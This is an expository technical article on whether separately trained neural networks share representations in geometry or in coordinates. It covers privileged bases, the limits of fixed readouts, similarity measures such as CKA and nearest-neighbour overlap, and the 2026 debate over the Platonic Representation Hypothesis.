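# Converging geometry versus converging coordinates in neural representations

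## What it means for two networks to have the same representation

An artificial neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called its activations, which it passes on. When researchers talk about a network's representation of a photograph or a word, they usually mean the activations of some layer in the middle of the network. Neuroscientists use the term similarly for the firing rates of cells in a brain area.

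Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights if they are trained from different seeds. The seed is the random number that sets the initial weights and usually the order of the data. Whether the networks' representations also differ is harder to say, partly because "different" can mean several things. For example, two networks may represent a thousand photographs with the same geometry, so that the distances between the photographs match exactly, but in different coordinates, so that no neuron in one network responds to the photographs the way any neuron in the other does.

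*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the question back to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out if two people experience colours differently. Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning all study it now, but exchange relatively few ideas across fields.

### A layer as a table of numbers

The activations of a layer with D units on N inputs form a table with N rows and D columns. Each row holds the layer's activations for one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, starts from this table, as does most other work on the problem.

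Neuroscientists call the pattern in a column the unit's tuning. The classic example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery of cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond selectively to edges at a particular orientation. Such a cell's tuning curve plots its firing rate against the orientation of the edge.

Each row is also a point in a space with D axes, one per unit. These axes are the native basis, the coordinates in which the network stores its activations. An analyst can use other axes, and three operations on the table's columns matter here. A permutation reorders the columns. A rotation replaces each column with a weighted sum of the old columns, with weights chosen to preserve the distances between points. An invertible linear map also replaces each column with a weighted sum, but the weights can be anything as long as another map can undo the operation.

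Each operation multiplies the table X on the right by a D × D matrix. For a permutation, the matrix P has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. For a rotation or reflection, the matrix Q is orthogonal, meaning QᵀQ = I. For a linear map, A can be any matrix that has an inverse. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix has an inverse, so each kind of operation is a special case of the next.

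### A snake, a rope and a flower

Take a layer with only two units, and three inputs: photographs of a snake, a coil of rope and a flower. Three networks give these activations:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 2) |
| Rope | (0, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) | (2, 0) |
| Flower | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −1.4) | (−1, −1) |

Network B's points are network A's points rotated by about 53 degrees, using the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The snake, at (2, 0) in A, moves to (0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0, 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0) = (1.2, 1.6) in B. The table lists inputs as rows, so the Q that multiplies it on the right is the transpose of this matrix. Network C's points are network A's points with the two coordinates swapped.

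In all three networks, the snake is √8 (about 2.83) from the rope, and the flower is √10 (about 3.16) from both. These distances alone therefore cannot distinguish the networks.

In A, a detector that fires when the first coordinate exceeds 1.5 fires only for the snake. In B the first coordinates are 1.2, −1.6 and 0.2, so it never fires. In C it fires for the rope. The detector is a fixed readout, meaning a function of the activations whose weights are set without any data from the network it will read.

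B still has all the information about snakes. The sum 0.6 × (first coordinate) + 0.8 × (second coordinate) is 2 for B's snake, 0 for its rope and −1 for its flower, the same values as A's first unit. But finding the weights 0.6 and 0.8 requires comparing B's responses to some inputs with A's. Any procedure that uses data from the new network in this way is an alignment step, which a fixed readout cannot use.

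### Four levels of agreement

Let X be the table from one network and Y the table from another, for the same inputs and with the same number of units. Four standards of sameness recur in the literature under various names. From loosest to strictest:

| Level | Equation | What stays the same | What can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a linear map | Y = XA | What a linear readout can extract once someone refits its weights | Distances, angles, the tuning of units |
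| In geometry | Y = XQ | All distances and angles | The tuning of units |
| In axes | Y = XPD | The tuning of each unit, up to its scale | The order of the units and their scales |
| In index | Y = X | Everything, including which unit is which | Nothing |

D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, one scale factor per unit. None of these equations holds exactly in real networks, so researchers measure how closely the tables satisfy them.

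Representations that agree up to an invertible linear map support the same linear readouts. If Y = XA, a readout with weights A⁻¹w on Y gives the same output for every input as one with weights w on X. The network's next layer can absorb A in the same way. Many authors also allow an affine map, which adds the same constant vector to every row. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) describe the advantages of this standard in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, but they also prove that it can require very little. When a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every table of full rank.

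A linear match between two networks is informative only when the inputs outnumber the units by a good margin. Network A has the snake at (2, 0) and the rope at (0, 2). Suppose another network has them at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), almost on top of each other. An invertible matrix maps one pair exactly onto the other, so the second network counts as a linear match for A even though it hardly distinguishes snakes from ropes. If affine maps are allowed, adding the flower places no constraint either, because some affine map carries any three points that are not on one line onto any other three.

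Agreement in geometry rules such cases out. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define the geometry of a representation by all the pairwise distances between its response patterns, and note that only rotations, reflections and shifts of the whole set of points leave it unchanged. Researchers usually remove the shift beforehand by subtracting the mean of each column, and often ignore a scale factor common to all units. The neurons' tuning determines the geometry, but different tunings can produce the same geometry. After a rotation, each unit's tuning curve is a linear combination of the old ones and generally looks unlike any of them. In network A, each unit responds at 2 to either the snake or the rope and at 0 to the other, while in network B both units respond to both. The distances alone don't show whether a few selective neurons carry a given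 distinction or many neurons share it.

Agreement in axes is the claim that the two networks contain the same units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, put it next to agreement in geometry as a pair of minimisation problems that differ in one symbol:

- the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q;
- the smallest value of ‖X − YP‖ over all permutation matrices P.

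The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Between networks A and C both quantities are zero, because swapping two coordinates is both a permutation and a reflection. Between A and B the best rotation again leaves a difference of zero, but the better of the two possible permutations leaves about 2.83. A's whole table measures about 3.16 on the same scale, so the unit-by-unit match is poor. These figures use the raw numbers, without the centring and rescaling that Khosla and Williams apply first. They make the stricter comparison because of the hypothesis that the numbering of neurons is usually arbitrary, while the tuning of individual neurons may recur from network to network.

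Agreement in axes implies agreement in geometry only if the units keep a common scale. Doubling the response of the second unit in network A moves the rope to (0, 4) and raises its distance from the snake from 2.83 to about 4.47, although both units respond to the same things as before. A measure that is invariant to both rotations and the scales of single units does not solve this, because it is then invariant to every invertible linear map, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. So the four levels form a strict ladder only when the scales match. The detector with its threshold of 1.5 also depends on scale. If the first unit of A responded half as strongly, the snake would reach only 1 and the detector would not fire.

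When two networks agree in index, no matrix is needed to map one onto the other, because unit 7 in one network corresponds to unit 7 in the other. This agreement can also be partial. If Yw = Xw for a particular set of weights w, a readout with those weights gives the same result on both networks, even if the two tables otherwise differ. Most networks agree fully in index at the output layer. In a classifier, the training labels determine which output column stands for which class, but they don't fix the order of the units in the hidden layers. Klabunde and colleagues warn against applying the usual similarity measures to the outputs. A measure that ignores the order of the columns would treat two networks as equivalent even when they put all their probability on different classes.

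One way to test whether hidden units with the same index represent the same thing in two networks is to connect the early layers of one network directly to the later layers of the other and measure how well the hybrid performs. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) call this identity stitching in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. Researchers more often put a small trainable map between the two halves, which tests a looser kind of agreement because the map can align the two representations.

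### Why the distinction matters

Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks compute, and they face this question when they want to say what individual neurons or directions stand for. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note by Chris Olah from June 2022, compares a network's activations to the memory of a computer program. A reader can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are, and someone who reverse-engineers a program has to assign a meaning to each position in memory. If a research group has catalogued these meanings for one network, the catalogue applies directly to a second network that agrees with the first in index. If the two networks agree only in axes, someone first has to match the neurons. If they agree only in geometry, an entry for a single neuron may not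 describe anything in particular in the second network, though an alignment step could still find the corresponding direction.

This problem is more immediate for people who merge models. One way to combine two networks is to average their weights entry by entry, which makes sense only if corresponding entries have the same function. For a purely linear layer, averaging the weights of networks A and C also averages their activations, so the snake and the rope both land on (1, 1). The merged network cannot separate them, although A and C each did so perfectly.

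Neuroscientists who compare brain scans from several people often use data from each person to map the responses into a common space first, as Muttenthaler and colleagues describe. Evolution has no such data. Suppose that genes lay down a circuit that triggers alarm at snakes, and that the circuit takes its input from a region of cortex that learns to recognise objects only after birth. The circuit's connections would have to be in place before the region responded to snakes in any particular way. Like the detector above, the circuit would be a fixed readout applied to a new network, in this case a different one in each animal. Whether any brain contains such a circuit is a separate question.

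### Privileged bases

Two networks that do the same job can differ by a rotation of their hidden activations. Brown and colleagues give the simplest case, a two-layer network without an activation function (the nonlinear step that most layers apply to each unit separately). Its output is f(x) = W₂W₁x, and its hidden activations are W₁x. If we rotate the activations with a matrix O, so that they become OW₁x, and replace the second layer's weights with W₂O⁻¹, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same for every input. The task therefore doesn't determine which hidden coordinates the network uses, so network A and network B would be equally good solutions.

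Interpretability researchers say that such a layer has no privileged basis. They usually cite *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) for the term, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) had already defined it. According to the earlier paper, in a transformer, the design behind most large language models, only the tokens, the attention patterns and the activations inside the MLP layers have a privileged basis. The residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to, does not.

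Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain the idea with word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. Multiplying the embeddings by a random invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by M⁻¹ gives a model that behaves identically but has totally different basis dimensions. In many other layers, part of the architecture breaks this symmetry. Their example is an activation function, which acts on each unit separately and so makes the units' axes different from all other directions. They write that in such a layer "there is an incentive for features to align with basis dimensions". A feature here is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a dog's snout. They reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis.

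A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and they often don't line up. Later uses of the term sometimes overlook this. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives superposition as one reason, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In one of the paper's small models, five features share two dimensions and form a pentagon, so at least some of them must lie between the two axes. Asking whether a single neuron has a clear meaning therefore requires a privileged basis, but even with one, the neuron may well not have a clear meaning.

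The 2022 definition is also a little narrow, because it covers only bases privileged by the architecture. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed that some coordinates of the residual stream stand out in trained transformers, although the architecture suggests they shouldn't. It is safer to call a basis privileged when either the architecture or the training process treats its axes differently from arbitrary directions.

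Even on the wider definition, a privileged basis is a property of one network, whereas the four levels of agreement are relations between two. The two are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. Networks A and C could both have a privileged basis, with the same two units and features perfectly aligned to the basis, and the snake detector from A would still fire for the rope in C. Conversely, if someone saves a network to disk and loads it on a second machine, the two copies agree in index in every layer, including the word embeddings, where no basis is privileged. Any readout built for one copy works on the other.

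## What a readout fixed in advance can read

The snake detector in the example failed on a second network with exactly the same geometry as the first. A few lines of algebra show why it failed and when a fixed readout would succeed.

### The transfer condition

Write network A's activations for one input as a column vector x, and the weights of a linear readout as a vector w, so that the readout's output is the weighted sum w·x. Suppose network B agrees with A exactly in geometry. Its activations for the same input are then Qx, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (it multiplies from the left here because x is a column, not a row of the table). Applying the same weights to B gives

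w·Qx = (Qᵀw)·x

So running the old readout on the new network amounts to running a different readout, with weights Qᵀw, on the old network.

A fixed readout w gives the same output for an activation vector x and its rotated version Qx when (Qᵀw − w)·x = 0. The outputs agree on all inputs only when Qᵀw − w is perpendicular to every activation vector in the data. If the activations span all the dimensions of the layer, only the zero vector meets this condition, so Qᵀw = w. The rotation can move other directions but must leave the direction of w fixed, just as the Earth's rotation leaves its axis fixed.

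The case against fixed readouts therefore has three premises: the weights are set without data from B, B matches A in geometry but possibly in nothing else, and nothing makes Q leave the direction w unchanged. The first defines a fixed readout and the second describes the situation under study. The third is disputed, because something in the architecture or the training might constrain Q in this way. A privileged basis alone wouldn't be enough, since Q could still be a permutation, as it is between networks A and C.

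Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, show how to move a classifier between networks when Q changes its weights. They trained five small networks on MNIST images of handwritten digits and carried the final classifier of one network (the donor) into the coordinates of another (the recipient). The donor's weights W become WQ, and its bias b becomes b + Wμ − WQν, where Q is a fitted rotation and μ and ν are the mean activations of the donor and the recipient. Both Q and ν come from the recipient's responses to a set of calibration images, which aren't available when a readout is fixed in advance. The layer has 512 units, and with fewer than 512 calibration images the fit determines Q only in the directions that their activations span. This is harmless as long as the activations for later inputs stay within those directions, because, as noted above, the readout only has to be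 right on the data.

### How badly a random rotation breaks a readout

Almost no rotation satisfies the condition exactly, but a readout could still be useful if Qᵀw pointed in nearly the same direction as w. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how closely their directions match. If the activations have mean zero and vary equally in all directions, this cosine is also the correlation between the readout's correct and actual outputs.

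For a random rotation in D dimensions, the cosine between the old and new readout directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√D. In 1,000 dimensions that is about 0.03, or an angle of 88 degrees. At that cosine, the old readout captures about 0.1% of the variance it should capture. Its mean squared error is about twice the variance of the signal, so a readout that always gave zero would do better. If the activations are normally distributed, a yes/no detector that splits the inputs in half would agree with the original on about 51% of them, or 49% if the cosine is negative.

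Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose they occupy only 10 of the 1,000 dimensions, and w lies within those 10. The typical correlation rises to about 0.3, but the output shrinks to about a tenth of its proper size, because w points mostly in directions in which B's activations hardly vary. A detector with a fixed threshold would almost never fire.

Small rotations do much less damage, whatever the dimension. If Q turns w by 10 degrees, the cosine between w and Qw is 0.98 and the yes/no detector agrees with the original on 94% of inputs. At 30 degrees it agrees on 83%. But many small off-diagonal entries in Q can add up to a larger rotation. In 1,000 dimensions, mixing 1% of each unit into every other unit, with random signs, turns a typical direction by about 18 degrees.

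So a fixed readout can tolerate some rotation, but two networks that differ by only a small rotation already share most of their coordinates, and something must have given them a common frame. Brown and colleagues supplied one deliberately by training a network, copying its first few blocks into a second network, freezing them, and training the rest of the second network from a new random start. They then tested the networks with identity stitching, in which the later layers serve as the fixed readout. Freezing two blocks was enough to clearly lower the stitching error compared with networks that shared nothing.

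### Nonlinear readouts

The problem also limits more complicated readouts. Let f be any function of the activations, linear or not, and suppose that the new network's activations could be gx instead of x, for any transformation g in some allowed set. Then f gives the right output on every such network only if f(gx) = f(x) for every g and every x. Such a function is called invariant. *Scalars are universal* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with an equivariant function, whose output transforms along with its input.

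Invariance leaves a readout with very little. All the vectors that the allowed transformations can produce from x form a set called the orbit of x, and an invariant function must give the same output everywhere on an orbit. The most that f can report is therefore which orbit x belongs to. Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019), in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*, call a quantity that takes a different value on each orbit a maximal invariant, and every other invariant quantity is a function of it. For a single activation vector, the levels of agreement come out as follows:

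| The networks agree | Allowed transformations | What a fixed readout can still report |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a linear map | Any invertible matrix | Whether the vector is zero |
| In geometry | Rotations and reflections | The vector's length |
| In axes, but units may differ in scale | Permutations and a positive factor for each unit | How many activations are positive, negative and zero |
| In axes, with a common scale | Permutations | The activations as an unordered set, including repeats |
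| In index | None | Everything |

The first row holds because, for any two nonzero vectors, some invertible matrix maps one to the other. In practice, a readout can't even test for zero, because a continuous readout that gives the same output for x, x/1000 and x/1,000,000 must also give that output for zero, which makes it constant. *Tensor fundamental theorems of invariant theory* (2020) covers the general case for polynomials. All the invariants are built from pairings of a readout with a vector, where the readout also transforms in a way that cancels the change to the vector. If the readout is fixed, the only polynomial invariants are constants.

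Villar and colleagues use a classical theorem that if rotations and reflections leave a function of several vectors unchanged, the function can depend only on the vectors' inner products. A single vector's only inner product is with itself and equals its squared length, so an invariant function of one vector can depend only on its length. If the new network's activations may also be shifted by an unknown constant vector, an invariant function cannot depend on length either.

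A readout of overall activity is thus an exception to the claim that fixed readouts fail when only geometry agrees. If snakes evoked a larger response than anything else in every network, a circuit that measured the length of the activation vector could detect snakes in every network. In the three-input example, length separates the flower (1.41) from the snake and the rope, but it can't separate the snake from the rope because both have length 2. The sum of the activations is less robust than the length. It is a linear readout with equal weights, so permutations leave it unchanged but rotations generally change it.

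With agreement in axes and a common scale, a fixed readout can also compute the largest activation or count the units that exceed a threshold. As Bloem-Reddy and Teh put it for sequences in general, the values remain but their order is lost. The readout can detect that some unit is very active but not which one, so it still cannot distinguish the snake at (2, 0) from the rope at (0, 2).

Requiring f to work for most rotations rather than all of them would not help, because a random rotation sends x to a random point on the sphere of vectors with the same length. Across many networks, any f therefore gives the same distribution of outputs for two inputs of equal length, and it ranks the snake above the rope as often as the reverse. Training the readout on a thousand other networks first, which the definition of a fixed readout allows, does not help either if their rotations are independent,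 since the best single linear readout for the whole collection then has weights close to zero. If the networks share a frame, the same training would find it.

### Decodable in both networks

Suppose researchers train one linear decoder on network A and another on network B, and both detect snakes with 95% accuracy. This shows that each network has some set of weights that works, but not that any one set works for both. If B's representation is A's rotated by Q, and the weights w work on A, then Qw works equally well on B, whatever Q is. Separately trained decoders are therefore equally accurate whether or not the rotation ruins a fixed readout, so their accuracy doesn't show whether a fixed readout would work on both networks.

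In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether a decoder works with an encoder it wasn't trained with. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct the image from it, five times, changing only the random seed. On MNIST, the mean squared error was 0.66 when a decoder was paired with its own encoder and 97.79 when it was paired with an encoder from another seed.

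The same paper also reports moving classifiers between two pretrained image encoders, both vision transformers. On CIFAR-100 with its classes grouped into 20, a classifier had an F1 score of 93 out of 100 with its own encoder and 6 with the other, about what guessing would give. In the other direction, the score fell from 91 to 5. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the classifiers scored 81 and 83 with their own encoders and below 0.1 with each other's. These two encoders differ in architecture as well as random start, so the autoencoder comparison better isolates the effect of the random start.

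### What it costs to find one feature

If the old weights don't transfer, the amount that must be learned to find new ones depends on the level of agreement. A direction in 1,000 dimensions has 999 free numbers. Recording only the sign of each coordinate would take 1,000 bits and give a direction whose cosine with the right one is about 0.8. If the networks agree in axes and the feature sits on a single unit, identifying that unit among the 1,000 takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits.

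Results in learning theory show a similar gap in how many labelled examples a learner needs. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) considers learners whose predictions don't change when the training and test inputs are rotated together. It proves that in the worst case any such learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to the dimension, even when the label depends on one coordinate. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which favours solutions with few nonzero weights, needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant coordinate, the L1 learner still had a very low error at 1,000 dimensions. With an L2 penalty, which doesn't favour any axes, the error rose quickly towards 50% as the dimension increased.

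Rotation-invariant learners include some of the most common ones. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, show that when gradient descent fits a logistic regression from zero weights, rotating the training inputs rotates the learned weights by the same amount. The procedure is therefore equivariant, and as *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) observes, such a learner has the same loss on every rotated version of a problem. Finding a single unit is as hard for it as finding an arbitrary direction, so its task would be no easier if two networks' axes agreed perfectly.

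Ghosh and colleagues quantify the difference for yes/no labels sampled at random from the true probabilities, with more examples (n) than dimensions (d). The excess loss of a rotation-invariant learner is at least of order (d − 1)/n. If the feature involves only s units, gradient descent can reach order s log d/n when each weight is written as a product of two trainable numbers, which makes learning depend on the choice of axes. For d = 1000 and s = 1, the first bound is about 145 times the second, ignoring constants that the bounds don't specify.

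When representations agree only in geometry, a better learner doesn't help, because nothing indicates the right direction in advance. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) proves that if the target direction in d dimensions is uniformly random, every algorithm has an expected squared error of at least (1 − k/d)² after k examples, averaged over all d examples. In 1,000 dimensions, the error after 500 examples is still at least a quarter of its initial value.

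These results assume inputs that span the whole space. If the activations occupy only 10 dimensions, a direction within them has nine free parameters, and most of the gap disappears. The results also count labelled examples of the feature itself, whereas an alignment step can use unlabelled inputs that both networks have processed.

### Features spread over many units

The 10-bit figure applies only if the feature sits on one unit. Picking out 10 units from 1,000 takes about 78 bits, not counting their weights. Under the bounds of Ghosh and colleagues, again without the constants, a learner that favours axes loses its advantage when the feature uses about 145 units. If the feature has a different weight on every unit, recovering the readout from agreement in axes means matching all 1,000 units, which takes about 8,500 bits. It may then be easier to ignore the axes and learn the direction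 from scratch.

Equal weights on all units are an exception, since no permutation changes them. A nonzero average weight can also make a fixed readout seem to transfer better than it does. For example, if the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, randomly permuting them gives a vector with a cosine of about 0.75 with the original. All of the systematic overlap comes from the average weight, so what transfers is a measure of total activity. The readout does no better than chance on inputs with the same total activity.

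### Readouts that take many activations at once

The theorem that Villar and colleagues use still allows a function of many activation vectors to depend on all the inner products between them, which rotation doesn't change. *Generalized Reduction to the Isotropy for Flexible Equivariant Neural Fields* (2026) restates the classical result that lengths and pairwise distances determine a set of vectors up to a rotation or reflection. A function with fixed weights could therefore extract a great deal from a new network, provided it receives the network's responses to many inputs.

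Moschella and colleagues chose a set of inputs as anchors and described every other input by the cosines between its activations and those of the anchors. A decoder trained on one network's cosines can read another network's without retraining. On MNIST, its error was 1.18 with its own encoder and 2.83 with an encoder trained from another seed. A decoder that read raw activations had an error of 97.79 when its encoder was swapped in the same way.

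The decoder's weights are fixed, but the procedure as a whole is not a fixed readout. Before the decoder can be used on a new network, someone has to present the anchors to that network and record its responses, which serve the same purpose as the fitted Q. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the method as an alignment that depends on a data correspondence between the two networks. "Zero-shot" means only that no further training takes place. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly say that comparisons based on distances can be seen as implicitly moving both systems into a shared space.

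A procedure without known anchors could compare the whole pattern of distances in the new network with a stored pattern. This would still be an alignment step, because it uses data from the new network, and it can fail even when the geometry matches perfectly. In the three-input example, the activation vectors for the snake and the rope have the same length and are equally far from the flower's, so swapping them leaves every inner product unchanged. Classifiers can approach the same situation late in training, in a state called neural collapse. As Truong and Phan describe it, the activations for each class contract around their mean, and the class means move towards equal distances from one another. With ten digits, any relabelling of the ten means is then a rotation or reflection, so the inner products can't show which mean belongs to the 3 and which to the 8. Identifying all ten means takes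 labelled examples from nine of the classes.

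## How far trained networks agree in geometry, and what an alignment step recovers

Networks A and B in the three-input example have exactly the same geometry. Separately trained networks have only approximately the same geometry, so it matters how closely they match and how much an alignment step can recover.

### Measures that ignore rotation

The four most common measures of similarity each compare two tables, X and Y, which hold two networks' activations for the same N inputs.

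Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks, works with covariances. In its linear form, after subtracting the mean of each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The same score can be computed from XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the N × N tables of inner products between inputs. It is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long vector.

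Procrustes distance, introduced earlier to measure agreement in geometry, is the smallest ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, usually with both tables centred and scaled to the same overall size. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and averages the fraction that the two networks share. For unrelated networks, this fraction averages k/(N − 1).

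| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Distances between all pairs of inputs | Rotations, reflections, shifts and a common scale, and a constant added to every distance |
| Linear CKA | Inner products between all pairs of inputs | Rotations, reflections, shifts and a common scale |
| Procrustes distance | Activations after the best rotation or reflection | Rotations, reflections, shifts and a common scale |
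| mKNN | Which inputs are nearest to which | All of these, and any change that keeps the order of distances from each input |

None of the four measures can detect agreement in axes, because each depends only on the inner products between inputs, and a rotation leaves these unchanged: (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Network A therefore gets a perfect score with both network C, which has the same two units, and network B, which has neither. A low score doesn't rule out shared units either. If we double the response of A's second unit, the new network has the same units up to scale, but its linear CKA with A is only 0.86. Finding shared units requires a measure that compares columns, such as Khosla and Williams's permutation distance.

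Rotating the activations can change the score in one common version of RSA. This version measures distance by the correlation of two inputs' activations across units. The correlation subtracts each input's average activation, which removes the component along the direction with equal weights on all units. Rotations that keep this direction fixed still leave the score unchanged, and most of them mix the units thoroughly.

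### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. Images and text are like shadows of the same world, and better models should recover more of that world.

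Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on more tasks in a standard benchmark also shared more nearest neighbours with each other. The researchers then compared the neighbours of Wikipedia images in vision models with the neighbours of their captions in language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, against 0.1 expected by chance with 1,024 image–caption pairs. Huh and colleagues left open whether this means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with a lot left to explain.

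They also gave a theoretical argument. Under idealised conditions, some contrastive learners, which learn to tell apart observations that occur together from observations that don't, end up with a representation f that satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

Here PMI, the pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how many times more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If images and text record the same underlying events without losing information, the PMI is the same for both, and so are all the distances. But the equation constrains only inner products. If f satisfies it, so does Qf for every orthogonal matrix Q, so even these idealised learners converge in geometry but not in coordinates.

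A more recent theorem has the same limit. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by matching the representations of paired observations. They prove that such networks, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation "up to one rotation" if both observations in each pair are of the same scene. In their experiments, a text model of this type with 109 million parameters aligned better with two image encoders than any language model they tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

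### The dispute over scale

Researchers began to dispute in 2026 whether real models converge in geometry as they grow. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that model size inflates some similarity scores. Linear CKA is high by chance when a network has many units relative to the number of inputs. Two unrelated tables of random numbers with as many units as inputs score about 0.5. Researchers also tend to report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which favors deeper models because they have more pairs.

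To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model so that each image was paired with a random caption, then recomputed the score, including the maximum over layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded, and replaced the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s was below τ. They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 image–caption pairs. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours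 but not on how far apart the inputs are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level of mKNN is k/(N − 1) for every pair of layers, but the chance level of CKA grows with the number of dimensions that a layer effectively uses. The threshold for a maximum over layers follows the pair with the highest chance level, even if the maximum itself came from a different pair. If one layer's effective dimension grows quickly with model size, the threshold can rise faster than the score. They measured the trend in CKA with language-model size, as a rank correlation averaged over vision models, in four families:

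| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead fixed the layers in advance, at mid depth or at the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. This is a good reason not to treat the loss of the trend as settled, but it doesn't establish global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a significant rank correlation. The trends also depend on preprocessing. At mid depth, the BLOOMZ trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN after Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, which clips extreme activations and scales every vector to length one. Without the clipping, they reversed to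 −1.00 and −0.92. (Clipping acts on each coordinate separately, so a score computed after it is no longer strictly blind to rotation.)

A third reading comes from You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They point out that mKNN differs from CKA in two ways: it looks only at nearby inputs, and it ignores the actual distances. To separate these two differences, they added a global measure that also ignores distances. It connects all the inputs by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. On the same 204 pairs, this measure also kept its upward trend after calibration. They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its distance differed between the models. When a 10% difference reduced the weight to about 0.39, average scores fell to 39% of their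 original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to about 6%, and the trend with capability flattened. On this view, the models agree on which inputs are related, near and far, but much less on the distances.

The evidence for the global half of that claim is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. The remaining shared links were more numerous than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with size.

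*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) is more sceptical and concludes that the models share "coarse semantics, not shared representations". It reports that the trend levels off for recent language models and that richer captions don't close the gap. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models still align much less with each other than with models of their own kind.

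Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the test set. With a fixed k, adding inputs brings the nearest neighbours closer, so the two models have to agree on finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased the test set from 256 images to 16,384 with k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. Which comparison seems more important depends on whether one cares about fine detail or about any shared structure at all.

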